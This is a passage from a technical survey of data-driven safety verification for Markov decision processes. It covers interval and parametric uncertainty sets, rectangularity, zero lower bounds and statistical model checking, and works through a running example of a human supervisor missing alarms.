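Mazumdar, Bujorianu and Wisniewski (2025), in *Data-Driven Robust Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with 20 states, runs of at most ten steps and a nominal failure probability of 50%. They let the transition probabilities vary from run to run by up to 20 percentage points in each state, which is more realistic for people than a constant rate. This raises the worst-case failure probability to 83%. When they estimate the transition probabilities from 100,000 samples for each state and action,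 the bound rises to about 93%. With one step left, the worst case is 70% and the bound from samples is 76%, so sampling adds 6 points over one step and about 10 over the full run.

Much of that last increase arises because they bound the error for each of the 20 possible next states separately and add up the errors, which gives an allowance of 5.8 percentage points per step. Their proof also divides the permitted error only among the next states, although a bound on the whole run requires the bounds for all states and time steps to hold at once. Dividing it among ten states and ten time steps as well would raise the allowance to 7.5 points and the bound to about 96%. With an L1 ball, even the full division would need an allowance of only about 1 point, and the bound would fall to about 85%.

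### Rectangularity

The inner step can treat each state and action separately because of a property called rectangularity. Pérez (2026) explains in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that in an (s, a)-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the distribution for each state and action independently of all the others. Interval MDPs always have this property because the bounds on one state's transitions place no limits on another's.

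Rectangularity makes the computation easy because the worst case for a whole run breaks up into many small problems, each of which the program can solve by sorting. Without it, the adversary's choice in one state restricts the choices elsewhere, and the program has to solve for them together. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey, reports that with discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less, evaluating a policy takes polynomial time if the set is convex and rectangular. For general non-rectangular sets the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Pérez proves that exact evaluation also takes polynomial time for (s, a)-rectangular sets described by linear inequalities, as they usually are.

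Rectangularity makes the bound pessimistic. Suppose a supervisor overrides the machine with an unknown probability between 20% and 80%, which is the same in every situation. In half of the situations overriding prevents harm, and in the other half it causes harm, so harm occurs half of the time whatever the probability is. A rectangular adversary can set the probability to 20% where overriding would help and 80% where it would hurt, which raises the robust bound on the probability of harm to 80%. No supervisor with one fixed tendency could behave this way. The bound is still correct, because the rectangular family contains every consistent supervisor as well as many impossible ones. Models with shared parameters exclude some of the impossible ones.

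The result also depends on what the adversary knows. In one small example in the survey, the same unknown probability affects two actions. An adversary who sees which action the system has taken can reduce the expected reward to 55, while one who must choose without seeing it can reduce it only to 75. With people, this corresponds to whether they can respond to what the machine has just done.

It matters less whether the adversary picks the probabilities once or again at every visit to a state. Iyengar showed that the robust value is the same in both cases for (s, a)-rectangular sets and fixed policies, and a similar result holds for the probability of ever reaching a state in an interval Markov chain. The bound on eventual failure therefore covers a supervisor whose miss rate drifts during use, as long as the rate stays within its interval. The data used to compute the interval must still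 satisfy the assumptions of the interval method.

Some sets lie between full independence and full coupling. Grand-Clément's 2026 lecture notes, also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, cover one called "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice", which limits how many times the adversary can deviate from the nominal model. This would suit a supervisor who might be unusually bad at a few tasks but is unlikely to be at the bottom of the range on all of them.

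### Intervals that contain zero

If an interval runs from zero to some positive number, the adversary can remove the transition. This can change which states a run can reach, and so turn a probability of 1 into 0.

Suppose the supervisor leaves the desk. In each minute there is a 0.1% chance that a critical alarm sounds and goes unanswered, and an unknown chance that the supervisor returns first. If the interval for returning includes zero, the adversary can choose zero, so the supervisor never returns and the worst-case probability of a missed alarm is 100%. If the analyst assumes a minimum of 0.01% per minute, the worst case falls to 91%, and with a minimum of 1% it falls to 9%. The result depends almost entirely on this minimum, which doesn't come from the data.

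Software often includes such a minimum anyway. PRISM's drone model uses 0.0001, and Suilen and colleagues keep every lower bound above a small positive number because they assume the analyst already knows which transitions exist. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, robust value iteration can handle zeros directly when the question is only whether a run reaches certain states. Zeros cause problems for more general temporal properties, such as a requirement that the supervisor keeps returning to the desk.

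Excluding zero without setting a positive minimum does not solve the problem. Sproston (2018), in *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains*, studied intervals that exclude their endpoints and gave algorithms for cases where a probability gets arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 without reaching it. In the example, the chance of coming back could be positive but so small that a missed alarm is almost certain.

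Giving every transition a positive probability is also a mistake. As *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) observes, every state can then reach every other, and any policy reaches the target with probability 1. If the target is an unsafe state, every system eventually fails. Confidence intervals have a similar effect in the worst case, because even an unobserved transition has an upper limit above zero. Over an unlimited number of alarms, a miss is certain even at the attentive supervisor's upper limit of 2.5%. A useful guarantee therefore generally needs either a limit on the run's length or a safe state in which the run can end.

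Bahmani and colleagues work out when lower bounds of zero make verification harder. They call an interval MDP stable if every transition either has a lower bound above zero or is impossible. All the MDPs in a stable interval MDP have the same possible transitions, so ordinary MDP analysis can identify the states that succeed with probability 0 or 1. In an unstable interval MDP, at least one interval includes both zero and positive values, and the analysis becomes a game against nature.

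The difference affects the automaton, a machine that follows a run and checks it against the specification. Some automata have to guess how the run will continue. In ordinary MDPs and stable interval MDPs, suitable automata can guess without changing the result. In an unstable interval MDP, the adversary can wait for the guess and then remove the transition it depended on. The analyst therefore needs an automaton that can resolve every guess from the past alone, and such automata can be much larger. All the drone and spacecraft models in the experiments were stable.

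Bahmani and colleagues argue that models learned from data are naturally stable, because every observed transition has a positive probability. That is true if the analyst treats unobserved transitions as impossible, but a safety analysis of human lapses cannot make that assumption. The supervisor model is unstable because nobody has seen an attentive miss. The choice of interval also affects stability. For the six distracted misses in 40 alarms, Hoeffding's lower limit is zero, while the lower limit of the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval with the same share of δ is 4.5%. A Clopper–Pearson interval always excludes zero once the event has occurred, so it avoids some of the instability that Hoeffding's method creates.

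### Likelihood-based and Wasserstein sets

Intervals limit each probability separately. Other sets limit the whole distribution over next states, and robust value iteration still works if the inner step is easy to solve. For example, researchers have modelled human drivers with more general convex sets.

A likelihood-based set contains every distribution under which the observed data would not be too improbable. Its usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions μ and ν is

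KL(μ‖ν) = Σ μ(x) ln( μ(x)/ν(x) )

If P̂ is the distribution observed over n trials, the data are less probable under a candidate P than under P̂ by a factor of exp(n × KL(P̂‖P)). For 160 alarms without a miss, this factor is 1/(1 − p)¹⁶⁰, where p is the candidate miss rate. Keeping every candidate whose factor is at most 1/δ gives p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/160), which is exactly the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. Analysts often use a lower cut-off that is valid only for large samples. At the usual 95% level, it would put the limit at 1.2% instead of 1.9%, even though a supervisor who misses slightly more than 1.2% of alarms has about a 14% chance of missing none of the 160.

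The order of the two distributions makes a large difference. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses the reverse order and limits KL(P‖P⁰), where P⁰ is a nominal model. If P⁰ gives an outcome zero probability, any P that gives it a positive probability has infinite divergence and falls outside the set. An analyst who used the supervisor's observed rates as P⁰ would therefore keep the attentive miss rate at zero, however few alarms the study contained. By contrast, *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that total variation and Wasserstein sets can include distributions that give probability to outcomes the nominal model excludes.

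In a file-system test by Baheri and Wei, one hazard did not appear in the logs. A method that used the observed frequencies unadjusted excluded that hazard and certified the system as safe, but the system then failed. Baheri and Wei's L1 sets allowed for the unseen hazard, and their guarantee held.

The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The analyst first has to define the distance between outcomes. Mazumdar and colleagues set the distance between any two different states to 1, so the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance. Their set is therefore an L1 ball.

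Graded distances can make the set more selective. Suppose a late response is at distance 1 from a prompt one, and a missed alarm is at distance 10. A radius of 0.02 then allows two percentage points of prompt responses to become late, but only 0.2 points to become misses. This makes the worst outcome hard for the adversary to reach, which is useful for safety only if the data justify the radius. After 160 alarms without a miss, the miss rate could still be as high as 1.9%. If all the observed responses were prompt, a distribution with that miss rate is at a distance of 0.19 from the observed one, nearly ten times the radius.

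## Parametric models with shared unknowns

A control room may have 300 kinds of alarm, and an interval MDP treats the supervisor's miss rate for each kind as a separate unknown. If the supervisor reacts equally reliably to every kind, there is only one unknown. A parametric MDP can represent this because it writes each transition probability as a formula in a few unknown parameters, such as r for a response and 1 − r for a miss, and the same parameter can appear in hundreds of transitions. Giving every parameter a value produces an ordinary MDP.

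The analyst supplies the formulas and uses the data only to estimate the parameters. In engineering, the formulas often come from the design. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) gives the example of a component that fails with the same probability in several configurations of a robot.

### Pooling the counts

The simplest use of shared parameters is parameter tying. If two transitions have the same formula, observations of either are repetitions of the same experiment, so the analyst adds their counts and computes one interval for both. The analyst also divides δ by the number of distinct formulas instead of the number of transitions.

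Suppose the supervisor has answered 20 alarms of each of the 300 kinds without a miss. With 300 separate one-sided Clopper–Pearson bounds and a joint confidence of 95%, each miss rate could still be as high as 35%. Pooling the 6,000 alarms gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the shared miss rate.

Engelen and colleagues use tying to improve a policy from a fixed set of past data. Their algorithm keeps to the old policy wherever there are too few observations, and tying leaves fewer such places because it pools observations. They also remove any action whose best possible outcome is worse than another action's worst possible outcome. An optimal policy would never take such an action, so nobody needs to collect data on how people respond to it. On their benchmarks, these techniques reduced the data needed by several orders of magnitude.

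Tying works only when the formulas are identical. A supervisor who is distracted for 20% of a day shift and 50% of a night shift has a different miss rate on each, so pooling the two would be a mistake. But both rates depend on the same two probabilities, those of missing an alarm when attentive and when distracted.

### From intervals to a region

Schnitzer and colleagues' method uses such partial overlaps. It first computes a confidence interval for each distinct formula, pooling counts where it can. Each interval then constrains the parameters, and the parameter values that satisfy every constraint form a region.

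Let x be the supervisor's miss rate when attentive and y the miss rate when distracted. Suppose the work schedule fixes the share of time the supervisor is distracted at 20% on day shifts, 50% on night shifts and 80% during maintenance. The three miss rates are then

- day: 0.8x + 0.2y
- night: 0.5x + 0.5y
- maintenance: 0.2x + 0.8y

Suppose the data give 2% to 6% for day shifts and 6% to 12% for night shifts, and nobody has recorded any alarms during maintenance. The maintenance interval is therefore 0 to 100%. With joint confidence of 95%,

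0.02 ≤ 0.8x + 0.2y ≤ 0.06

0.06 ≤ 0.5x + 0.5y ≤ 0.12

Neither x nor y can be negative. Drawn on a graph, these constraints enclose a four-sided region with corners at the following values:

| x (attentive) | y (distracted) | Miss rate during maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 9.6% |
| 0% | 24% | 19.2% |
| 2% | 22% | 18.0% |
| 6% | 6% | 6.0% |

A linear formula takes its highest and lowest values at the corners of the allowed region, so the miss rate during maintenance is between 6% and 19.2%. These bounds come entirely from alarms in conditions other than maintenance.

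This step does not lower the confidence level. If the formulas are right, the true x and y satisfy every constraint whenever all the intervals are correct, which happens with probability at least 95%. The region therefore contains the true values with at least that probability.

### Why the exact problem is hard

The tightest bound on harm is the highest failure probability over the region, with the same x and y in every state. If one alarm sounds in each of the three conditions, the chance of at least one miss is highest at the corner x = 0, y = 24%, where it is 32.3%. Checking four corners is enough to find the maximum in this small example, but finding it in large models is much harder.

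Shared parameters generally make the uncertainty set non-rectangular, and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that the general problem is then NP-hard. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) explains that the problem is NP-hard even if the policy is fixed and the set has only flat sides.

Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give a proof based on the well-known hard puzzle of deciding whether a set of cities joined by one-way roads has a round trip that visits every city exactly once.

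1. Each city becomes a state, and there are no actions to choose. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road.
2. The probabilities of the roads leaving a city must add up to 1. The proof requires the same of the roads entering it, which ties the states together.
3. A run earns a reward each time it is in the starting city, and later rewards count for less. The adversary therefore tries to delay every return.
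4. With n cities, the average time between returns is at most n steps. The reward can reach its theoretical minimum only if every return takes exactly n steps, which requires a round trip through all the cities.

A program that could compute the worst case efficiently could therefore also solve the puzzle efficiently. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes another standard hard case, a chain whose parameters lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy linear constraints. The supervisor's parameters lie in the same kind of region. Both constructions need many parameters, so a model with two or three may still be manageable.

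When parameters are shared, the best policy may also depend on the whole history. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a parameter is either 0 or 1 and the first transition reveals which. A policy that uses this information does better than any policy based only on the current state. Similarly, a supervisor's response to the first alarm is evidence of how they will respond for the rest of the shift.

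Li and colleagues propose a slow algorithm that finds the true worst case and a faster one that approximates it. The approximation is risky in a safety argument because it can miss the worst parameter values and give a bound that is too low.

### What each relaxation gives up

Schnitzer and colleagues enlarge the set of models until robust value iteration can solve it. The bound remains valid because the enlarged set contains every model in the original. They compare three versions.

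The rectangular relaxation lets the adversary choose a different point in the region for each state and action. In the supervisor example, the adversary can use x = 2% and y = 22% for the day shift, then x = 0 and y = 24% during maintenance. This raises the chance of at least one miss from 32.3% to 33.2%. The loss is much larger for the supervisor with a fixed tendency to override the machine, where the relaxation still gives 80% instead of 50%. The relaxation is also slow, because it requires solving a linear optimisation problem for every state and action in every round. Checking all the corners of the region is an alternative, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

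The expression-wise relaxation keeps only the lowest and highest values of each formula over the region, which also discards the links between different outcomes of the same action. If the chances of ignoring an alarm and of calling a colleague both depend on y, the adversary no longer has to use the same y for both. In return, the program can solve two linear problems per formula at the start and then work with an ordinary interval MDP. In the supervisor example, each action has only two outcomes, so this relaxation gives the same result as the rectangular one.

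The parameter-wise relaxation keeps only the range of each parameter, which is 0% to 6% for x and 6% to 24% for y. It requires solving only two linear problems per parameter, but it loses the relationship between x and y. The adversary can set x to 6% and y to 24%, which gives a miss rate of 15% on night shifts, although the data limit that rate to 12%.

| Condition | Interval from data | Expression-wise | Parameter-wise |
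|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2–6% | 2.4–6% | 1.2–9.6% |
| Night | 6–12% | 6–12% | 3–15% |
| Maintenance | 0–100% | 6–19.2% | 4.8–20.4% |

The parameter-wise intervals are worse than those from the original data for day and night shifts, but far better for maintenance. An analyst can avoid the worse results for day and night shifts by keeping the overlap of the two intervals.

Some formulas multiply parameters. For example, if a supervisor notices an alarm with probability a and then chooses the right response with probability b, the chance of success is ab. Such products can give the region curved sides, so Schnitzer and colleagues enclose each product between flat surfaces called McCormick envelopes. If a lies between 0.8 and 1 and b between 0.6 and 1, the envelope at a = 0.9 and b = 0.8 allows values from 0.70 to 0.74, while the true product is 0.72. The program then uses the constraints to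 narrow the ranges of a and b, which tightens the envelope. It repeats this step until the improvement is small.

### Results on simulated benchmarks

Schnitzer and colleagues added their method to the PRISM model checker and tested it on 18 models ranging from 357 to about 1.7 million states. They simulated 100,000 runs of each model with randomly chosen actions and computed bounds at a confidence level of 99.9%. The interval method used the same data and also included parameter tying, so the comparison isolates the effect of the region.

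The clearest difference was in a model of a Mars rover that has to reach a target while keeping in touch with a controller over two unreliable channels. One version has 191,868 states and about a million transitions, but only 643 distinct formulas and six parameters. The interval method put the probability of success between 0 and 0.797, which does not rule out that the rover always fails. The expression-wise relaxation put it between 0.488 and 0.515, which means that the rover fails about half of the time. This relaxation took 115 seconds, compared with 92 for the interval method, while the rectangular relaxation did not finish within two hours.

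The table gives results for this model and four others.

| Model | States | Quantity | Interval method with tying | Expression-wise relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | 191,868 | Probability of success | 0–0.797 | 0.488–0.515 |
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 294,458 | Probability of success | 0.628–0.920 | 0.754–0.850 |
| Betting game, 50 rounds | 13,500 | Expected coins | 14.4–65.3 | 25.8–28.7 |
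| Customer engagement | 19,994 | Expected cost | 39.1–45.4 | 41.3–43.8 |
| Underwater glider | 357 | Expected time | 41.1–44.6 | 42.5–42.8 |

For the aircraft, the rectangular relaxation narrowed the range further, to 0.769–0.838, but took five times as long. The parameter-wise relaxation was less dependable. In a smaller customer model, it gave a range of 16.6 to 5,422 for the expected cost, while the interval method gave 38.4 to 49.3.

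At least one published result appears to be wrong. For a glider model with 2,397 states, the reported expression-wise range is 58.8 to 59.1, but the interval method's reported relative gap implies a true value of about 68. An appendix gives 67.9 to 68.1 for the rectangular relaxation, so the lower figures may be a clerical error.

Schnitzer and colleagues also tested the methods during data collection, using each new model to decide which actions to try next. The rectangular relaxation needed up to about ten times fewer runs than the interval method to reach the same guarantee.

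None of these experiments used human data. The customer model comes closest, simulating five types of customer who respond differently to light, medium and aggressive marketing. More importantly, the simulator generated the data from the same formulas that the method then used, so the experiments show how much correct formulas can help but not what happens when a formula is wrong.

### When the formula is wrong

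The method partially checks the formulas. The region is empty when no parameter values satisfy all the constraints. If the formulas are correct, this happens with probability at most δ, so an empty region is evidence against the model. Separate intervals can't reveal such a conflict because they don't have to be consistent with each other.

However, the formulas can be wrong even when the region is not empty. Suppose maintenance is so absorbing that the supervisor misses 40% of alarms when distracted by it, compared with 15% when distracted at other times and none when attentive. The true miss rate during maintenance is then 32%, well above the bound of 19.2%. The day and night records still fit the formulas perfectly, so the region is not empty. Collecting more of these records makes the error harder to see. With unlimited data from both shifts, the miss rates would be exactly 3% and 7.5%,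 and the method would give x = 0, y = 15% and a miss rate during maintenance of exactly 12%.

Two different linear formulas with two unknowns can nearly always fit the data. To test the model, the analyst needs observations from more conditions than there are parameters, and enough observations to expose a conflict. With three misses in ten maintenance alarms, the Clopper–Pearson interval at error probability δ/3 runs from about 4% to 71%. It overlaps the predicted range, so the region is not empty and the false bound of 19.2% remains. With 32 misses in 100 alarms, the interval starts at about 21%, above the predicted range, so the region is empty.

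Pooling can hide an error before the region is computed. Suppose a supervisor watches 20 panels that each raise 200 alarms. The true miss rate is 1% on 19 of the panels and 20% on the last, which is badly placed. The expected total is 78 misses in 4,000 alarms. If the analyst assumes one miss rate for all the panels, 78 misses give a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 2.4%. The region cannot be empty, because there is only one formula and one interval, but the bound for the last panel is too low by a factor of about eight. Comparing the panels before pooling would reveal the problem, since about 40 of the 78 misses would be on one panel.

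Schnitzer and colleagues recommend returning to the original intervals if the region is empty. This is safe only if those intervals don't depend on the rejected formulas. Their method pools counts before computing the intervals, so an analyst who no longer trusts the formulas should recompute the intervals from the separate counts.

### Formulas about people

The method is most convincing when the formulas come from well-tested physics. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) considers a drone whose mass is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. The equations of motion specify how the mass affects the drone's speed and position, so the same unknown mass can safely be used throughout the model. There is no comparable equation for how a second task affects a supervisor's chance of missing an alarm.

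Human reliability analysis has formulas of a suitable form. SPAR-H, a method developed for the US nuclear regulator, multiplies a basic error rate by factors for stress, complexity, training and other conditions. If the analyst treats the basic rate as unknown and the factors as known, hundreds of situations share one parameter. But the bound is then accurate only if the factors are. Suppose operators answer all of 3,000 alarms in calm conditions, which limits the basic miss rate to 0.1%. If the analyst assumes that time pressure multiplies the rate by 10, the limit under pressure is 1%. If the true factor is 50, the limit should be 5%, and no amount of data from calm conditions would reveal the error. An error of this size is plausible in methods that rest partly on expert judgement.

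Learning raises a similar problem. The error rate of Yang and colleagues' students fell from 2.4% to 0.7% over four sessions. One natural formula reduces the rate by the same proportion in each session, and another makes it fall as a power of the session number. Both can match these two figures exactly, but for the tenth session the first predicts 0.06% and the second predicts 0.31%. Both predictions may be too low, since experienced professional operators had an error rate of 0.6%. Researchers could fit a curve that levels off, but they would need another parameter and more sessions to estimate it.

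A formula that holds for each individual can also fail when applied to a group's average. Suppose a backup alarm sounds whenever a supervisor misses the first one, and each person misses both with probability p², where p is their own miss rate. If half of the supervisors miss 2% of alarms and half miss 20%, the average miss rate is 11%. Putting 11% into the formula gives a 1.2% chance of missing both, but the true average is 2.0%. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) allows the parameters to vary between environments, which for human data could mean drawing separate parameters for each person.

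Psychology is a better source for the direction of an effect than for its exact size. For example, the claim that distraction does not make people miss fewer alarms is much easier to defend than a particular multiplier. The analyst can add this claim to the model as the constraint x ≤ y. This constraint is weak, and in the supervisor example it changes nothing because every point in the region already satisfies it.

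The analyst can also treat the formulas as approximate. If each miss rate may differ from its formula by up to three percentage points, the upper limit during maintenance rises from 19.2% to 27%. That is still far more informative than 100%, but it is too low for the supervisor who finds maintenance unusually absorbing, whose miss rate is 32%. To cover that case, the analyst would need a larger allowance, and could determine its size only from observations made during maintenance.

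## Statistical model checking and PAC guarantees

An analyst who doesn't trust any formula for the supervisor's behaviour can instead observe complete runs of the system and count how many end in harm. Statistical model checking uses sampled runs to estimate the probability that a system satisfies a formal property, such as never reaching an unsafe state. The result is usually a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, meaning that the estimate has at most a δ chance of being more than ε from the true probability.

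### Counting failures in whole runs

Every run either reaches an unsafe state or does not, so the methods for a single behavioural probability also work for independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality, solved for the number of runs n, gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the analyst needs 18,445 runs. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval instead, which needs at most 9,701 runs for the same guarantee. Neither number depends on how many states the model has, and a simulator only has to store the current state and the count of failures.

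Counting whole runs also removes the need to assume the Markov property within a run. Suppose each run is one shift, and the supervisor's 200 alarms came from 20 shifts of ten alarms each. If the six misses fell in six different shifts, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound on the chance of a shift with at least one miss is 51%. If all six fell in two shifts, the bound is 28%. The interval model gives 66% in both cases because it ignores how the misses cluster. But the 200 alarms now count as only 20 observations, and the shifts still have to be independent.

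Many statistical model checkers use methods that do not guarantee the stated confidence. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of current tools. When the user fixes the number of runs, five of eight tools use a method whose coverage never falls below the stated level. When the user fixes ε and the tool decides when to stop, only two of ten do.

The errors can be large when we estimate average damage instead of the probability of harm. Suppose one run in 1,000 causes damage of 1,000 units and the others cause none. A sample of 500 runs then has a 61% chance of containing no damage, in which case the textbook interval is the single point zero. Budde and colleagues found that, in an example with a rare, very large outcome, nominal 95% intervals from 500 runs covered the true value only about 39% of the time.

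If the damage has a known maximum, they recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the whole distribution of damage at once. For a fixed number of runs, its confidence interval for the average is never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide. Without a known maximum or other information about the system, samples can support a lower bound on average damage but not the upper bound that a safety case needs.

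### Wald's sequential test

An analyst who only needs to know whether the failure probability is acceptable can use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which doesn't require fixing the number of runs in advance. The analyst picks an acceptable failure probability and an unacceptable one, and after each run compares how probable the data so far are under each.

Suppose a miss rate of 1% is acceptable and 3% is not. The likelihood ratio of the 3% rate to the 1% rate starts at 1. Each missed alarm multiplies it by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and each answered alarm multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. The analyst rejects the supervisor if the ratio reaches 20 and accepts if it falls to 1/20. With these limits, the chance of rejecting a supervisor who misses 1% of alarms is at most 5%, and so is the chance of accepting one who misses 3%.

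A supervisor who answers every alarm passes after 147 alarms, and one miss adds about 54 answered alarms to the number needed to pass. A supervisor who misses three of the first 17 alarms is rejected. A fixed-size test with the same error rates would need roughly 500 alarms regardless of how the supervisor performed.

The saving has two drawbacks. If the true miss rate lies between 1% and 3%, which statisticians call the indifference region, the test may return either verdict. Budde and colleagues therefore treat this region as the counterpart of ε. The test also doesn't estimate the miss rate, so an analyst who later needs to know whether the rate is below 2% has to do a separate analysis.

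### Policies nobody has tried

Direct counting gave the supervisor a bound of 5.8%, tighter than the interval model's 10.2%. But all 200 alarms came from one policy, under which the system sounded the alarm and did nothing else, so the count gives no bound for a policy that also slows the machine down.

An analyst could test every candidate policy separately, but the number of candidates grows very quickly. With two actions in each of ten states, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies that depend only on the current state. If the guarantee has to hold for all of them at once, the union bound raises the requirement to 53,102 runs per policy, or about 54 million in total.

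Some tools avoid this by choosing actions at random, and others test a sample of policies. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) points out that both approaches give only a lower bound on the highest probability that any policy could reach. A safety claim needs an upper bound if somebody else makes the choices, such as an operator who may press the buttons in any order, because the sample could have missed a more dangerous sequence.

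The alternative is to estimate every transition and solve the resulting interval MDP, whose bounds hold for all policies at once. The bounds are informative as long as the data cover each action in the states where the policy uses it. The example with 1,024 policies has only 20 distributions to estimate. This approach again requires the Markov property, and its memory use can grow with the square of the number of states.

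Whole-run sampling can also help with parametric models, where solving the model for each set of parameter values is slow. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) estimates the result by simulation at selected parameter values and fits a simpler function to the estimates. The total margin of error is the sum of the margins from the simulation and the fit. The guarantee is relative to a probability distribution over the parameters, so an analyst who wants to cover every possible supervisor still needs a bound over the whole parameter region.

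### Known and unknown transitions

How much the analyst must observe depends on what they already know. In a white-box setting, they know all the transition probabilities. In a grey-box setting, they know which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. In a black-box setting, they know neither.

Kueffner and colleagues note that if runs of a black box have no time limit, no amount of data is enough on its own for a useful guarantee, because a single unobserved transition can change the result completely. The supervisor who leaves the desk is an example. Limiting the number of steps removes this problem, because a very improbable transition can then change the result only slightly.

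The standard remedy is to assume a minimum transition probability, p_min. The chance of overlooking a particular transition in n attempts is then at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ, which falls below δ once

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min)

This is the bound for a clean record, solved for n. With δ = 0.05, a p_min of 1% requires 299 observations, and a p_min of 0.01% requires 29,956. The requirement applies to each relevant state and action, and δ is divided among them.

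With enough observations, an analyst can turn a black box into a grey one by identifying the possible transitions. Kueffner and colleagues suggest using part of δ, for example half, for this step and the rest for estimating the transition probabilities. To identify the transitions, the analyst computes a lower bound on the probability of each next state seen so far. When these bounds add up to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, which is too small for an unseen transition.

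The assumption is reasonable for some systems, such as chemical reactions, where researchers often know bounds on the rates. Kueffner and colleagues quote an opposing view, that for error rates it is hard to name a minimum probability but possible to list the transitions. This view fits the supervisor better, because an analyst can list the supervisor's possible actions (ignoring the alarm, calling a colleague, leaving the desk) and add an unsafe state for anything else.

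All of these methods also assume that the system's state is observable, so a model of attention has to rely on a visible sign such as gaze direction.

### From a proof of possibility to practical methods

*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) gave the first statistical method for MDPs whose runs have no time limit. Its algorithm takes as input the starting state, the available actions, p_min, and upper limits on the numbers of states and actions. It stores a few numbers for each state-action pair, including an upper and a lower estimate, rather than building a model. It changes an estimate only after averaging a very large batch of samples.

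The batches were far too large for practical use. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, calculated that a model with 272 states would need about 10³³⁸ steps before the first update. A computer taking one step per nanosecond since the beginning of the universe would have taken only about 10²⁶ steps by now.

The proof also contained an error. One lemma applied a bound for independent events to dependent ones, and its conclusion was also false. Brázdil and colleagues corrected the lemma in their 2024 revision. They describe the algorithm's main contribution as proving that such a guarantee is possible.

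Ashok and colleagues made the approach practical by counting transitions and building a partial model. In a toy example, one of five samples reaches the target state and four reach a dead end. With an error probability of 0.1, Hoeffding's margin is 0.48, so the probability of reaching the dead end is at least 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32. The algorithm assumes all the remaining probability could lead to the target, which gives an upper bound of 0.68 on the probability of reaching it. The 2014 algorithm would have needed more than a billion steps before it could change its bound.

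They tested the method on 16 models for 30 minutes each. In the grey-box setting, the final interval was narrower than 0.01 for 15 models. In the black-box setting, it was narrower than 0.1 for only six, and for five it was still the vacuous interval from 0 to 1. On a wireless network model, the method gave the exact answer with information about which transitions exist, and an interval 0.87 wide without it. These widths may be somewhat too narrow, because Kueffner and colleagues later found that the program did not divide δ correctly.

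The remaining inefficiency was partly statistical. Meggendorfer and colleagues replaced Hoeffding's inequality with tighter intervals and stopped allocating δ to probabilities that do not affect the result. For example, if the system is certain to reach the same outcome from every state in a group, the exact probabilities inside the group are irrelevant.

They also merge steps. In the supervisor model, the analyst can estimate the probability of "distracted and missed" directly as 6 in 200, and that of "attentive and missed" as 0 in 200. This leaves two unknowns instead of three, each with more observations. With δ = 0.05 split equally, the upper limits are 6.4% and 1.8%, so the failure probability is at most 8.2%, down from 10.2%. Merging everything into a single count gives the same 5.8% bound as direct counting. Each merger tightens the bound, but the analyst can no longer work out how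 the failure probability would change if the supervisor were distracted more often.

To measure the total effect, Meggendorfer and colleagues recorded the width of the interval the older method produced from a set of samples, then counted how many of those samples their own method needed to produce an equally narrow one. The table shows six of their nine cases.

| Model | Interval width | Samples, older method | Samples, improved method | Ratio |
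|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network address set-up, with deadline | 0.042 | 61,140 | 455 | 134 |
| Network address set-up | 0.066 | 8,880 | 112 | 79 |
| FireWire connection, with deadline | 0.075 | 56,160 | 24,732 | 2 |
| Pac-Man game | 0.172 | 1,560 | 99 | 16 |
| Agreement protocol | 0.338 | 5,520 | 754 | 7 |
| Wireless network, with deadline | 0.914 | 2,483,520 | 179,046 | 14 |

A hundredfold reduction in samples is the best case, and even a large reduction does not guarantee a useful bound. For the wireless network with a deadline, the improved method needed one fourteenth as many samples, but the resulting interval still covered more than 90% of the possible values.

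### Stopping when the bound looks good

Ashok and colleagues divide δ among the rounds of data collection and analysis, giving half to the first, a quarter to the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds δ. Most later papers used all of δ in every round. The reasoning was that only the last interval matters, since the algorithm discards the earlier ones.

Suppose a supervisor misses exactly 3% of alarms, and a team wants to report that the miss rate is below 3%. The team recalculates the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound after every alarm and stops as soon as the bound is below 3%. This gives it repeated chances to make a false claim. It can stop after 99 alarms with no misses, after 157 with at most one, or after 208 with at most two.

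Each of these events alone has a probability of just under 5%, as the method guarantees, but the team succeeds if any of them occurs. The chance of a false report is 4.9% if the team gives up after 99 alarms, 7.5% if it continues to 157, and 9.3% if it continues to 208. Statisticians call this problem optional stopping.

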